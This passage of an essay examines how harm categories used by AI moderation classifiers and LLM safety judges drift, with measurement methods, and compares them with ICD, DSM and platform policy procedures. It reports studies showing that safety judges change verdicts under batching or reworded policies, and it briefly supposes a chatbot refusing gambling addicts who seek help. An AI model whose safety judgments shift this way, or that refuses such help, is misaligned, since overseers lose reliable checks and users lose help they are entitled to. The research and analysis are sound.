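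Accuracy scores barely showed the problem, because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. But the number of flags sometimes changed a lot. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches. An operator using it that switched to batches to save money would flag over a third fewer comments, even if its users and rules stayed the same.

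Xie and Alanwar assigned comments to batches at random and didn't make harmful ones rarer, so their study doesn't test the effect in the dot experiment. *AMEL* (2026) comes closer by placing the same item after a history of verdicts that are 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split, and measuring how the next verdict shifts. The bias didn't grow as the history went from five verdicts to 50, so keeping sessions short may not prevent it.

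Replacing the model mainly affects borderline cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 ways of setting up a language model to judge whether answers were correct. The set-ups averaged 96.5% accuracy, and all 60 gave the same verdict on most items. But on ambiguous items, two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Harm categories have many more ambiguous items than a test of factual answers, so a routine model upgrade could change which borderline cases a category includes without changing accuracy on clear ones.

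An edit that seems cosmetic can have the same result. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed for every rewrite. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to the front had the largest effect on most of the models. For three of the four small models, it changed 6% to 9% more verdicts than running the original policy again. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rewording.

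When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. That is several times the effect of moving the exceptions, so their figures don't really support their conclusion that the models react to cosmetic and genuine changes with comparable strength. The models mostly followed the policy, but a 9% change is still large enough to ruin a comparison between two months.

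Models can also change their verdicts too rarely. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of items when given new context that might have mattered. An operator could therefore announce a revised category while the model keeps applying the old one. The judges changed their verdicts more often on unfamiliar material, so their labels are probably least stable for newly proposed categories.

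### Watching the residual class

The cheapest warning sign is the share of items in the residual class, "Other". Suppose it rises from 2% of flagged items in one quarter to 5% in the next. A common way to measure such a change is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether the applicants in a credit-scoring model have changed:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

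Here $p_i$ is the share of items in group $i$ before the change and $q_i$ is the share afterwards. By custom, analysts ignore values below 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major change. With two groups, "Other" and everything else, the calculation is:

$$0.03 \times \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} \;-\; 0.03 \times \ln\frac{0.95}{0.98} \approx 0.0275 + 0.0009 \approx 0.03$$

This is well below the alarm threshold, although the residual class, "Other", has more than doubled. The index wouldn't reach 0.1 until "Other" held about 8.6% of the items. It is insensitive here because the remaining 98% of items hardly moved.

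A two-proportion test gives the opposite impression. If the company labelled 10,000 items in each quarter, "Other" grew from 200 items to 500. The test divides the difference between the shares by the variation that chance would produce if the true share had stayed the same, using the combined share of 3.5%:

$$z = \frac{0.05 - 0.02}{\sqrt{0.035 \times 0.965 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.03}{0.0026} \approx 11.5$$

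Values above about 2 are already unusual by chance, so a $z$ of 11.5 leaves almost no doubt that the share has changed.

The two results are consistent because PSI measures how far the whole distribution has moved, while $z$ also depends on the number of items. With only 200 items per quarter, the same rise from 2% to 5% would give a $z$ of about 1.6, which chance could easily produce. With a million items per quarter, a rise from 2.00% to 2.05% would give a $z$ of 2.5, even though the change would be too small to matter. The test also assumes that items are independent. If one customer's automated system produced 250 of the extra 300 items, the $z$ of 11.5 would greatly exaggerate the evidence for a general change.

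An operator would therefore do better to watch the residual class directly, with an alarm for a large relative rise and a test to rule out chance. Someone then has to read a sample of the 500 items. They may find that the rise comes from a new harm, from reviewers choosing "Other" more readily, or from familiar cases that used to go into a neighbouring category.

### Labelling the same items twice

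The company can distinguish these explanations better with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that it relabels at intervals. Because the items stay the same, neither growth in traffic nor a rise in the harm can affect the result.

Suppose the company keeps 2,000 conversations from January, of which its reviewers flagged 200 as harassment. In December, reviewers who can't see the old labels go through the set again and flag 260. The category now catches 1.3 times as much. Over the same period, the company's monthly reports of harassment rise from 1,000 to 1,560, or by a factor of 1.56:

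$$\frac{1{,}560}{1{,}000} = 1.56 = 1.3 \times 1.2$$

If the anchor set is representative, the wider category accounts for a factor of 1.3 in the increase, leaving a factor of 1.2. If the number of conversations also grew by 20%, harassment is no more common than before. If the number of conversations stayed the same, harassment has gone up by about 20%, much less than the 56% rise in the raw count.

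If the reviewers added 75 flags and removed 15, the 95% interval for the estimate of 1.3 is about 1.2 to 1.4. The remaining factor could then be from 1.1 to 1.3, before allowing for chance variation in the monthly reports. A small anchor set can show that a category has widened without showing precisely how much.

Health statisticians have made the same correction for decades. In 1999 the United States moved its death statistics from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 and ICD-10). To measure the effect, government statisticians coded deaths from 1996 under both editions. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9 to get a comparability ratio. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reported ratios of 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, 1.19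 for septicaemia and 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease.

Without these ratios, the figures for 1999 would have been misleading. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 31%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,730 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives about 64,100, so nearly all of the drop came from the new rules, which more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness. Deaths from Alzheimer's disease almost doubled, from 22,725 to 44,536. Dividing that 1.96-fold increase by the ratio of 1.55 leaves an increase of about 26% that the new rules don't explain.

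Even that remainder may not mean that more people were dying of the disease. Doctors may have become more willing to write "Alzheimer's" on a death certificate, and coding the same certificates twice can't reveal a change in how doctors fill them in. An anchor set likewise can't show whether users have become more willing to report harassment, because the reports come from outside the labelling process.

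The move to ICD-10 was announced, so the statisticians knew when to code deaths twice. A category's meaning can also drift without any announcement, so a company has to relabel its anchor set on a schedule to detect it. Adding a category to an incident database is like the ICD-10 revision, because the editors know when the change happens.

Relabelling with a language model needs a further control, because the labels vary even when nothing has changed. In tests by Weng and colleagues, rerunning an identical prompt changed 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model. The company should therefore label the anchor set at least twice in December, then compare how much those runs differ from each other with how much they differ from January's labels. Labelling items in batches adds more variation, so the company should also keep the batch size and order the same, or label each item separately.

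Anchor sets also become outdated. Conversations from January contain no examples of a scam that began in June, so they can't show whether the category has widened to include it. To check, a company can save the January classifier and run it alongside the current one on December's conversations. This works if the company holds the old model's weights, but not if a supplier has withdrawn the model. It also doesn't work for human reviewers, who can't go back to judging conversations exactly as they did in January.

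*Who Drifted* (2026) uses fixed human ratings to tell whether a falling score means that an AI system has got worse or that the model judging it has changed. The experiments changed the judge, the system, both or neither partway through streams of 1,200 items. The method cost about 64% as much as having a stronger model check every item. A cheaper version that checked fewer items cost 21% as much but missed most of the cases where the system had got worse.

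### Comparing what is inside a category

A category's contents can change while its count stays level. An operator can look for this with a two-sample test on the conversations' embeddings. It takes 2,000 conversations labelled "fraud" in January and 2,000 from December, and trains a simple classifier on half of them to guess the month. If the category still contains the same sort of thing, the guesses for the other half will be right about 50% of the time. If they are right 56% of the time on those 2,000 conversations, the result is more than five standard errors above chance, and the contents have almost certainly changed. (Sangfor's novelty score, by contrast, measures one conversation at a time.)

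The test doesn't show whether fraudsters changed their methods or reviewers changed their labels. Running it on all traffic helps a little, because a change in labelling is more likely if the conversations labelled "fraud" look different but the traffic as a whole doesn't. But a new scam could alter the fraud category and still be too small to affect the traffic as a whole, so someone still has to relabel a sample. The embedding model must also stay the same, or the test may detect the change of model instead.

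Sometimes the company can't read the conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft monitors an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. A language model inside the protected system labels each request by 21 attributes, such as purpose, tone and subject, and only these labels leave the system. Software then scores how closely their distribution matches that of a test set, where 1 means identical and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffling. A test set that staff assembled by hand scored 0.28, and one that the software generated from the live distribution scored 0.92.

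This is a sensible way to respect privacy, but every figure depends on the model that assigns the labels. If Microsoft replaced that model, differences in how the new one labeled conversations would look like a change in what users wanted. Anyone using the method to track harms would need an anchor set as well, perhaps of invented conversations that staff were allowed to read.

Levit and colleagues also revised the labels. They had a model write requests from sets of labels, had the classifier label those requests, and checked which labels differed from the originals. They then merged labels that the model kept confusing, split ones that were too broad, and rewrote definitions. The average mismatch fell from 0.28 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. These deliberate revisions don't count as drift, but like drift, they make earlier and later figures impossible to compare unless somebody labels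 a sample under both versions.

### Auditing the definition

If relabelling shows that a category has moved, the next task is to find out why. Tai and Li propose an audit for codebooks that language models apply. It has five steps:

1. Compare the model's labels with human ones and find the categories it handles worst.
2. See which categories it confuses them with.
3. Read five to ten documents for each common confusion and decide what caused it.
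4. Rewrite only the definitions that are unclear and that someone can repair without changing what the category is for.
5. Test the new wording on documents that played no part in the first four steps.

Most of the judgement comes in the third step, where the auditor chooses among four causes. The model may have misapplied a clear rule. The human label may be wrong, or people may have labelled similar documents differently. The definition may be vague or contradictory. Or the definition may not cover the case, so settling it would require a new rule.

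The audit's first example was a list of 12 kinds of political violence in Pakistan. The model did worst on "Other". It recognised only 42% of the reports that humans had put there, and labelled 30% of them "Assassination". It also put some riots, assassinations and acts of terrorism into "Other". Reports wrongly added to "Other" partly offset those wrongly removed, so the size of the category alone would have understated the errors.

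Tai and Li traced the trouble to two definitions. "Other" covered whatever didn't fit elsewhere and had no positive criteria for its use. "Assassination" required deliberate targeting, but under a note to coders it also applied when someone found a body with bullet wounds. After they rewrote both passages, the F1 score for "Other" on 1,045 new reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score for "Riot" also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although they hadn't changed its definition.

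They did not rewrite the definition of government attacks on civilians, another category on which the model did badly. People had labeled nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses differently, so rewriting the definition to raise the score would have meant fitting it to inconsistent labels.

The second example, the codebook for statements about EU summits, contained a contradiction. One passage classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed statements about the future to count as claiming credit. After Tai and Li clarified the rule, F1 for statements that share credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65. But a different revision that they wrote for a second model improved that model's results on the same category and worsened the first model's. A definition that works well with one classifier may therefore need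 another audit when the company changes supplier.

An audit of this kind checks a codebook at one date, so it doesn't detect drift unless the company repeats it. Its main use here is to find vague clauses that reviewers and models have to interpret for themselves, because that is where a category's meaning is most likely to change. It also shows which cases the definition doesn't cover. Adding a rule for one of those cases changes the category rather than just editing its wording, so somebody with authority ought to approve it.

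### Whether a wider category is a worse one

Suppose the company examines the 75 conversations that its reviewers passed in January and flagged in December. It knows roughly how many more users the category now affects, but not whether the earlier or the later reviewers were right. The anchor set gives 1.3 in either case. The widening was probably a mistake if most of the 75 are sarcastic remarks between friends, but it was an improvement if they are threats in slang that nobody on the team understood in January.

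It would be a mistake to assume that the original labels are correct. If officials had reread old resignation forms in the late 1970s, after learning the term "sexual harassment", they would have found more cases of it than their predecessors had. Monitoring software would have reported this as drift, and returning to the earlier standard would have meant missing those cases again. Tai and Li likewise caution that their higher F1 scores don't establish that the new definitions are right.

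The company could narrow the disagreement by checking whether people who receive sarcastic messages block the sender, or leave the service, as often as people who receive direct insults. If they do, the case for the wider category is stronger. But the company would still have to decide how much distress justifies closing an account, and whether preventing that distress is worth punishing some users who were only joking. It can then either tell reviewers to return to the January boundary or adopt the December one as a dated revision.

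## How disease classifications admit new categories

A company that wants to openly adopt a wider harassment category needs a procedure. Medicine has two long-established procedures. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11), which governments use to count illnesses and deaths. The American Psychiatric Association maintains the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM).

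Statisticians wanted an agreed list of diseases long before they had one. WHO's reference guide to ICD-11 quotes William Farr, the first medical statistician at the General Register Office of England and Wales, who complained in the 1830s that each disease had three or four names and each name was used for three or four diseases. Harm taxonomies have a similar problem today, since they put fraud under several different headings.

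From 1900, governments revised the international list roughly every ten years, and a disease that appeared between revisions had no category of its own. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, six years after the conference that settled the ninth revision and eight years before the one that settled the tenth. In 2000, WHO began updating the list between revisions.

### How WHO adds a disease

Anyone can propose a change to the disease classification on WHO's website after giving their name and affiliation and declaring any conflicts of interest. A proposal is about 500 words long and cites published evidence, and a proposal for a new disease must also describe it. A proposal for a new code should explain how the cases would be coded if WHO rejected it. This explanation shows whether the disease is missing from the classification or already has a code that the proposer wants to split.

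The proposal then goes through five steps:

1. WHO checks that it is complete. Proposals that need expert review wait until 28 February, when WHO sends out the year's batch.
2. Specialist groups comment in two rounds. The Medical and Scientific Advisory Committee looks at the science, and two reference groups consider the effect on statistics of deaths and of illness.
3. A small group from the Classification and Statistics Advisory Committee recommends accepting or rejecting it.
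4. The full committee tries to reach a consensus at its October meeting. If it can't, it may defer the proposal or hold a further meeting with experts.
5. WHO makes the final decision.

The committee's voting members come from WHO's collaborating centres and member states. They make the recommendation, and they have to keep the statistics consistent. The scientists who chair the specialist groups may comment but not vote.

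An accepted change doesn't take effect at once. The larger its effect on international statistics, the longer it waits.

| Change to ICD-11 | When it can take effect |
|---|---|
| New search term | At any time |
| New detail below the five-character level | Every year |
| New code at the four- or five-character level | Every five years, or sooner in an emergency |
| Rules for coding deaths and illnesses | Every ten years |
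| Renumbering or reordering existing codes | Only in a new revision |

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopts whole revisions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, the Assembly adopted ICD-11 in May 2019, and it came into effect in January 2022. Under the written procedure for updates, the Assembly has no vote on individual diseases.

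Countries also decide when to use a revised classification. AIHW, the Australian government's health statistics agency, says Australia endorsed ICD-11 in 2019 but has not yet decided to use it. A disease can therefore have an international code that no Australian hospital uses.

WHO can accept a disease as a search term without giving it its own code, so doctors can look up a rare disease by name while statisticians keep counting it under a broader heading. WHO also forbids changes to the meaning of an existing code. If a concept is out of date, the proposer has to ask WHO to retire the old code, add a new one, or both. This stops editors from quietly widening a category, but doctors can still apply the old definition more loosely.

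A presentation to a US advisory committee, NCVHS (2023), put the number of proposals processed through the open website at 17,300, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 18,000, from 99 countries. These totals include small corrections as well as new diseases, so they don't show how often a new disease is accepted. Hundreds of proposals were still waiting for review around 2020, according to Dx Revision Watch's *A round up of updates on ICD-11*.

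### How psychiatrists revise the DSM

The DSM is also open to proposals from anyone. In *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, the American Psychiatric Association asks for data showing that a change would make diagnosis more valid, that clinicians can apply it reliably, and that it would be useful in practice. Proposers must also consider what harm the change might do. Minor corrections don't require data.

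One of five review committees examines the proposal and reports to a Steering Committee of experts, whom the association vets for conflicts of interest. If the evidence is good enough, the association publishes the proposal for public comment. The Steering Committee then sends its recommendation and a summary of the comments to the Board of Trustees, which makes the final decision. (A 2021 account of the process adds approval by the association's Assembly, but the current page mentions only the Board.)

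*Iterative Revision of the DSM* (Appelbaum, Leibenluft and Kendler, 2021), written by the DSM Steering Committee's chair and two vice-chairs, reports that the committee received 29 proposals in its first three years. It returned 17 with requests for more data, and none of those had been resubmitted by the time the paper was written. Prolonged grief disorder was the only new diagnosis approved.

Another proposal was to make suicidal behaviour a diagnosis. The committee agreed that clinicians should be able to record it, but decided that it is a behaviour that occurs with many disorders, or with none. It therefore put suicidal behaviour on a separate list of conditions that may need attention but are not disorders. A harm taxonomy could include a similar list for things that reviewers should notice but the company has no reason to forbid.

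Appelbaum and colleagues acknowledge that few research groups can afford the large studies a new diagnosis needs. They add that researchers may have little interest in collecting evidence to delete an old category, and that a rare condition may never have enough patients to study. The process therefore tends to preserve what is already in the manual.

Postpartum psychosis, a rare and dangerous illness that can follow childbirth, has become the main example. The current diagnostic manual, the DSM, has no separate diagnosis for it, so clinicians diagnose another disorder and note that it began during pregnancy or within four weeks of delivery. Mirhom (2026), in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, argues that the evidence now supports a more specific diagnosis. Aftab (2026), in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis*, argues more angrily that if the manual rests on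 expert agreement, its editors should be able to add a condition that experts agree on. Instead, Aftab writes, the manual has become a "convoluted bureaucratic contraption".

The American Psychiatric Association is planning a successor to the current DSM that it could update more often. In January, its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) suggested renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) treated the new name as settled. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the successor still had no publication date.

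On the American Psychiatric Association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders*, the planners describe a "living" manual, published online first. They want to add new findings as soon as they can without disrupting clinical work, but they haven't decided how often to update it. The existing committee is still assessing proposals. One, on how to specify the severity of autism, was open for public comment until 30 April 2026, according to the association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)*.

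The planners also intend to hold focus groups with patients and the people who care for them. These would give people affected by a diagnosis a regular way to be heard, whereas gay activists in 1970 had to disrupt meetings to get a hearing. Patients still wouldn't have a vote on the Board.

### Prolonged grief disorder

The DSM has a section called "conditions for further study", which contains provisional categories with working definitions for researchers to test. Clinicians aren't supposed to use them for diagnosis. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association added a form of lasting, disabling grief to the section under the name "persistent complex bereavement disorder".

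The awkward name reflected a disagreement between two research groups. Holly Prigerson's had proposed criteria for "prolonged grief", and Katherine Shear's had proposed a different set for "complicated grief". The association combined parts of both.

Both groups already had evidence that the condition was more than ordinary sadness. In a 2009 study, Prigerson and colleagues interviewed 291 bereaved people repeatedly over about two years. Those who met the criteria six to twelve months after the death were more likely than the others to have mental health problems and difficulty functioning later.

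Treatment results are more striking evidence that prolonged grief differs from depression. In 2016 Shear and colleagues published a trial with 395 participants that compared the antidepressant citalopram with a placebo, each given with or without a therapy designed for grief. About 83% of those who got the therapy and the placebo improved, compared with 55% on the placebo alone. Adding citalopram to the therapy raised the figure only to 84%, although it did reduce symptoms of depression. If prolonged grief were simply depression after a death, the drug should have helped more with the grief. This kind of evidence gave little support to the diabetes clusters.

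The groups had studied slightly different conditions, which was a problem for the DSM. When one group submitted a proposal, the review committee asked for more data and for the other group's views. In June 2019 the association brought both groups and an independent panel together for a day, which Appelbaum and colleagues believe was a first for the manual. The participants agreed on a single set of criteria, and each group then tested the criteria on data it already had. After public comment and some rewording, the Steering Committee, Board and Assembly approved the diagnosis. The process took more than two and a half years, and the diagnosis entered the manual in 2022.

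For adults, the death must have happened at least 12 months earlier. The person must long for the dead person or be preoccupied with them nearly every day, and have at least three of eight other symptoms, such as emotional numbness or a feeling that life is meaningless. The grief must cause serious distress or impairment and clearly exceed the norms of the person's culture or religion.

ICD-11 has a diagnosis with the same name, but its minimum is six months. A widow whose husband died nine months ago can therefore have the disorder under ICD-11 but not under the DSM. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), the DSM reportedly uses a longer period than the research supported because its developers feared a public backlash. If so, the threshold is partly a concession to critics who thought the diagnosis would turn mourning into an illness.

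Jerome Wakefield, who proposed the harmful-dysfunction account of mental disorder, made that objection in 2012. The symptoms on the proposed lists also occur in normal grief, and many people's grief continues to ease well after six months. Someone who is still in pain may therefore be recovering slowly, with no failed mechanism. Other critics worried that doctors would prescribe drugs to mourners, or that people would feel ashamed of missing someone for too long.

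Supporters could reply that the diagnosis applies to a minority of bereaved adults, about one in ten according to a 2017 review by Lundorff and colleagues. They could also cite Shear's trial, which found that a specific treatment helps.

The trial is good evidence against the charge that a diagnosis wouldn't help patients. It doesn't answer Wakefield's objection, because treatment can relieve normal pain as well as illness. Prigerson's finding doesn't answer it either, since people with severe but normal grief might also do worse over the following year. The association could reasonably decide that the benefit justified the category. It still had to decide how much grief is too much, and the clause about culture leaves part of that decision to the clinician.

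### Gaming disorder

WHO and the American Psychiatric Association classify excessive gaming differently. The association's DSM has listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study since 2013. WHO made "gaming disorder" a full diagnosis in ICD-11, among the addictive disorders.

Under WHO's definition of gaming disorder, a person loses control over gaming, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the damage. Long hours of gaming alone don't meet this definition. The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment, and it normally lasts at least a year.

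In 2017 Aarseth and colleagues, more than two dozen researchers in all, published an open paper asking WHO to drop its proposal to add gaming disorder. They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drug use and gambling, and that experts disagreed about the symptoms. Some people who play a great deal may be coping with depression or loneliness, so treating the gaming could miss the main problem. The researchers also feared that a formal diagnosis would feed a moral panic, leading parents and doctors to treat healthy children, and would discourage researchers from asking whether the disorder existed.

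Supporters replied that a diagnosis would help people get treatment. *ICD 11*, an encyclopedia article, quotes a reply that stigma is a risk with many accepted mental disorders, and that without the diagnosis insurers could call gaming "a normal lifestyle activity" and refuse to pay for care. That worry has some basis, since *Respiratory Therapy* notes that insurers use ICD codes when deciding what to reimburse.

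The reply addresses stigma fairly well, but the complaint about evidence less well. An insurer's need for a code shows why a category would be convenient, but the same argument would support a code for any distressing habit. WHO's definition meets part of the objection because it requires real impairment and leaves out withdrawal and tolerance, two signs of drug addiction that the DSM's version includes and that critics found hard to apply to games.

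NewsClick, reporting on the member states' discussion of ICD-11, complained that the United States had again taken a position that matched industry arguments. The games industry had an obvious financial interest in keeping the diagnosis out, but that doesn't make the researchers' objections wrong.

The two organisations had much the same studies. WHO decided that people needed help under a common definition, while the psychiatrists have kept the category provisional. Both positions are defensible, which suggests that settling the question required a view about what the list was for as well as the evidence.

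### Codes for emergencies

Each ICD-10 code begins with a letter, and WHO designed the system with U left free for later additions and temporary classifications. It also reserved a set of blank codes, starting with U07.0, and asked for them to be built into hospital software in advance. In an emergency, WHO could then give a meaning to a code that the software would already accept.

In September 2019, American doctors were treating patients with severe lung injuries whose cause was still unknown. WHO assigned the code U07.0 to "vaping-related disorder" that month, which let health services count the cases. Investigators later linked most of them to vitamin E acetate, an additive in some cannabis vapes.

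The United States, where the outbreak occurred, has its own version of ICD-10 and introduced U07.0 only in April 2020. By then the outbreak had subsided, and the federal health agency had stopped publishing regular case counts. Until April, hospitals had to combine existing codes for lung damage and vaping.

WHO assigned COVID-19 the code U07.1 in early 2020. In March it added U07.2 for patients diagnosed without a positive test, so that statisticians could count confirmed and suspected cases separately. Even the fast route included some expert review. According to *WHO Advances Implementation and Integration of ICD-11 and Related Medical Classifications*, WHO activated the COVID-19 codes in response to requests from member states, after consulting its committees and reference groups.

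American statisticians decided not to use U07.2 for deaths because US death certificates don't usually record test results. As a result, death counts are hard to compare between countries that used both codes and countries that used only one, even though all these countries followed the same international list.

The codes had a narrow purpose at first, but one of them, U07.1, soon affected hospital payments in the United States. In March 2020 Congress called for a 20% increase in payments to hospitals for COVID-19 inpatients covered by Medicare, the public insurer for older people. From April, Medicare used U07.1 to identify those patients. This gave hospitals a financial reason to use the code, and in September Medicare began to require a positive test in the patient's records for the higher payment, though weaker evidence had been enough for counting patients.

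### Borrowing the procedure for harm categories

An AI company could use WHO's proposal form with few changes. The question about how cases would be coded without the new category is especially useful, because the answers would distinguish harms that the classifier had missed, such as gambling at Sangfor's bank, from splits of an existing category, such as taking romance scams out of "fraud". An open form would also let users and outside researchers propose categories or object to them, which an internal review of clusters doesn't allow. The company would need enough staff to read the submissions, or it would have a backlog like WHO's.

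The DSM's section for further study has a close equivalent in software. A classifier can apply a provisional category silently, recording what it would have flagged without blocking anything. The two grief groups needed a workshop and months of analysis to compare definitions, but a company with saved conversations could run two definitions over all of them in an afternoon. It would still have to wait to learn whether anyone got hurt. It should also set a date for deciding whether to adopt the category, since internet gaming disorder has been listed for further study for 13 years.

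Written criteria would help most if they covered a category's consequences as well as its accuracy. Sangfor's F1 requirement covers only accuracy, whereas the DSM's form also includes a question about the harm a change could do. For a gambling category, one such harm might be that a chatbot refuses to help addicts who ask for it.

WHO's ban on changing the meaning of a code would have exposed the harassment problem, because the company would have had to retire the old category and create a new one, with a date and a version number, to include sarcasm. Users could then see which rule applied to them in January. Statistics from before and after each revision would not be directly comparable, but the company could measure the difference by labelling a sample under both versions, as the death statisticians did.

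WHO's timetable is far too slow to copy, however, because scams, unlike cancers, change in response to detection. Scammers rewrite their scripts as soon as a guardrail starts to catch them, so a category that waited five years for a code would describe a scam no longer in use. The emergency codes are a better model, but given what happened to U07.1, a category that staff create overnight for counting should need a further decision and better evidence before the company uses it to close accounts.

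Clinicians can also check whether a category fits a patient before applying it. A psychiatrist who suspects prolonged grief disorder can ask how the patient is managing at work and what their family considers normal, and then decide against the diagnosis. A classifier usually has only the text. Psychiatrists make mistakes too, and a bad category in the DSM can affect millions of people, as the diagnosis of homosexuality did. But thousands of clinicians apply the category, and some will notice that it doesn't fit. A guardrail applies the same rule to every conversation. If it checks ten million conversations a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it makes 10,000 mistakes a day.

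Supporters of gaming disorder could argue that a diagnosis can get a patient treatment, so leaving a condition off the list can keep people who have it from being treated. Few harm categories can be defended this way, because a harm label usually gets the user a refusal or a closed account. The argument does work well for exceptions such as a self-harm category that leads a chatbot to offer a crisis line. The other categories mainly benefit people other than the user, who therefore has much less reason to accept the label.

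## How platforms and AI companies add categories to their policies

Internet platforms have been adding rules for much longer than AI companies, and users of both seldom benefit much when their own activity is banned. A platform owns its service, so it can adopt a category without the committees and comment periods that WHO requires, though some platforms have consulted outsiders anyway. The table compares seven changes, two of which narrowed or removed a category.

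| Change | Who noticed the problem | Whom the company consulted | Who decided | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook bans deceptive networks, 2018 | Its security staff | No public consultation | Facebook | Facebook |
| Twitter bans dehumanising speech, 2019 | Users, researchers and staff | The public and outside experts | Twitter | Twitter |
| An industry body widens a shared list of terrorist content, 2021 | Outside critics | Researchers and civil-society groups | The industry body | The platform that removed the post |
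| Meta loosens its hate-speech rules, January 2025 | Its executives | Nobody it named | Meta | Meta, then the Oversight Board, for single posts |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | Its staff | Outside researchers, on the wider revision | OpenAI's leadership | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI adds tests for emotional reliance, October 2025 | Families, reporters and staff | More than 170 clinicians | OpenAI | Nobody (the tests penalise no user) |
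| Anthropic bans cruelty to its models, October 2026 | Its staff, in tests | Customers, on the wider policy | Anthropic | Anthropic, for suspended accounts |

### Fake accounts with ordinary opinions

In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements. The content of the posts mostly broke no rule. Many of the ads were about immigration, race or gun rights, and an American could have posted them freely. Facebook already banned fake accounts, but it needed a new category to cover whole networks, including any genuine accounts that took part.

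Facebook's security staff defined a category by conduct and called it "coordinated inauthentic behavior". In December 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained that it covers groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

Facebook published fairly concrete evidence for individual cases. When it removed 32 pages and accounts in July 2018, it released sample posts and reported that the network had spent about $11,000 on ads and that more than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of its pages. It also shared information with researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. But Facebook chose what the researchers saw, and nobody outside the company could check how many similar networks it had left alone.

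Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argued in *Slate* in 2020 that the category's boundaries were unclear. Political campaigns coordinate all the time, and their supporters repeat slogans others wrote. That summer, teenagers and fans of Korean pop music organised online to book seats at a Trump rally they didn't plan to attend. They were coordinated and insincere, but few people would put them in the same category as a Russian influence operation.

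Facebook also didn't always enforce the category after adopting it. In 2018 Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at the company, found hundreds of pages posing as people to praise the president of Honduras. *The Guardian* later reported that Facebook took almost a year to remove them. Zhang had no authority to act on what she found, and the managers who had it gave other countries priority.

### Asking outsiders first

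Twitter published its proposed category before adopting it. On 25 September 2018, it proposed banning language that dehumanises anyone for belonging to an "identifiable group", and gave people two weeks to comment. The draft drew on academic work to distinguish comparing people to animals or viruses from treating them as objects, much as the psychologist Nick Haslam, who later described concept creep, had done in 2006. Twitter also cited scholars who link dehumanising language to violence.

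More than 8,000 people from over 30 countries replied to Twitter's draft rule. Many thought "identifiable group" was too broad, because it included occupations and political beliefs. Some wanted to be free to insult hate groups, and others pointed out that fans affectionately call one another "monsters" or "kittens". In July 2019 Twitter adopted a rule that covered only religious groups. It extended the rule to age, disability and disease in March 2020, and to race, ethnicity and national origin that December. Existing rules already banned racial slurs and threats, but it is still odd that the new rule protected religious groups for 17 months before it protected ethnic minorities.

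The consultation improved the definition because staff learned about ordinary uses of the words that they might otherwise have banned. It was weaker as a measure of public opinion, since respondents were self-selected and Twitter published only a summary of their responses. Twitter also handled the rule change fairly. If someone reported an older tweet that broke the new rule, the author had to delete it but didn't face suspension for it.

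The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, consulted experts instead of the general public. It runs a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one company adds a hash, the others can find copies without exchanging the files. To decide which groups counted as terrorist, the forum relied mainly on a United Nations sanctions list, which consists largely of Islamist organisations.

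The gap this left became obvious in March 2019, when a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. The killer belonged to no group on the list. GIFCT set up a procedure for footage of such attacks, but the wider imbalance remained and drew criticism from researchers and human-rights groups.

In July 2021 GIFCT published an assessment and papers it had commissioned from outside experts. It then widened the taxonomy to include attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications, and links to terrorist material. Readers could compare the experts' arguments with what GIFCT adopted, which they couldn't do with Twitter's summary.

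Each member company, not GIFCT, decides whether to remove a post that matches a shared hash, so the same category can lead to a deletion on one platform and no action on another. A mistaken hash can also spread to many companies at once. A user whose post is removed because of it can complain only to the platform that removed the post, even though that platform's staff may not have made the mistake.

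### Meta's forum and its Oversight Board

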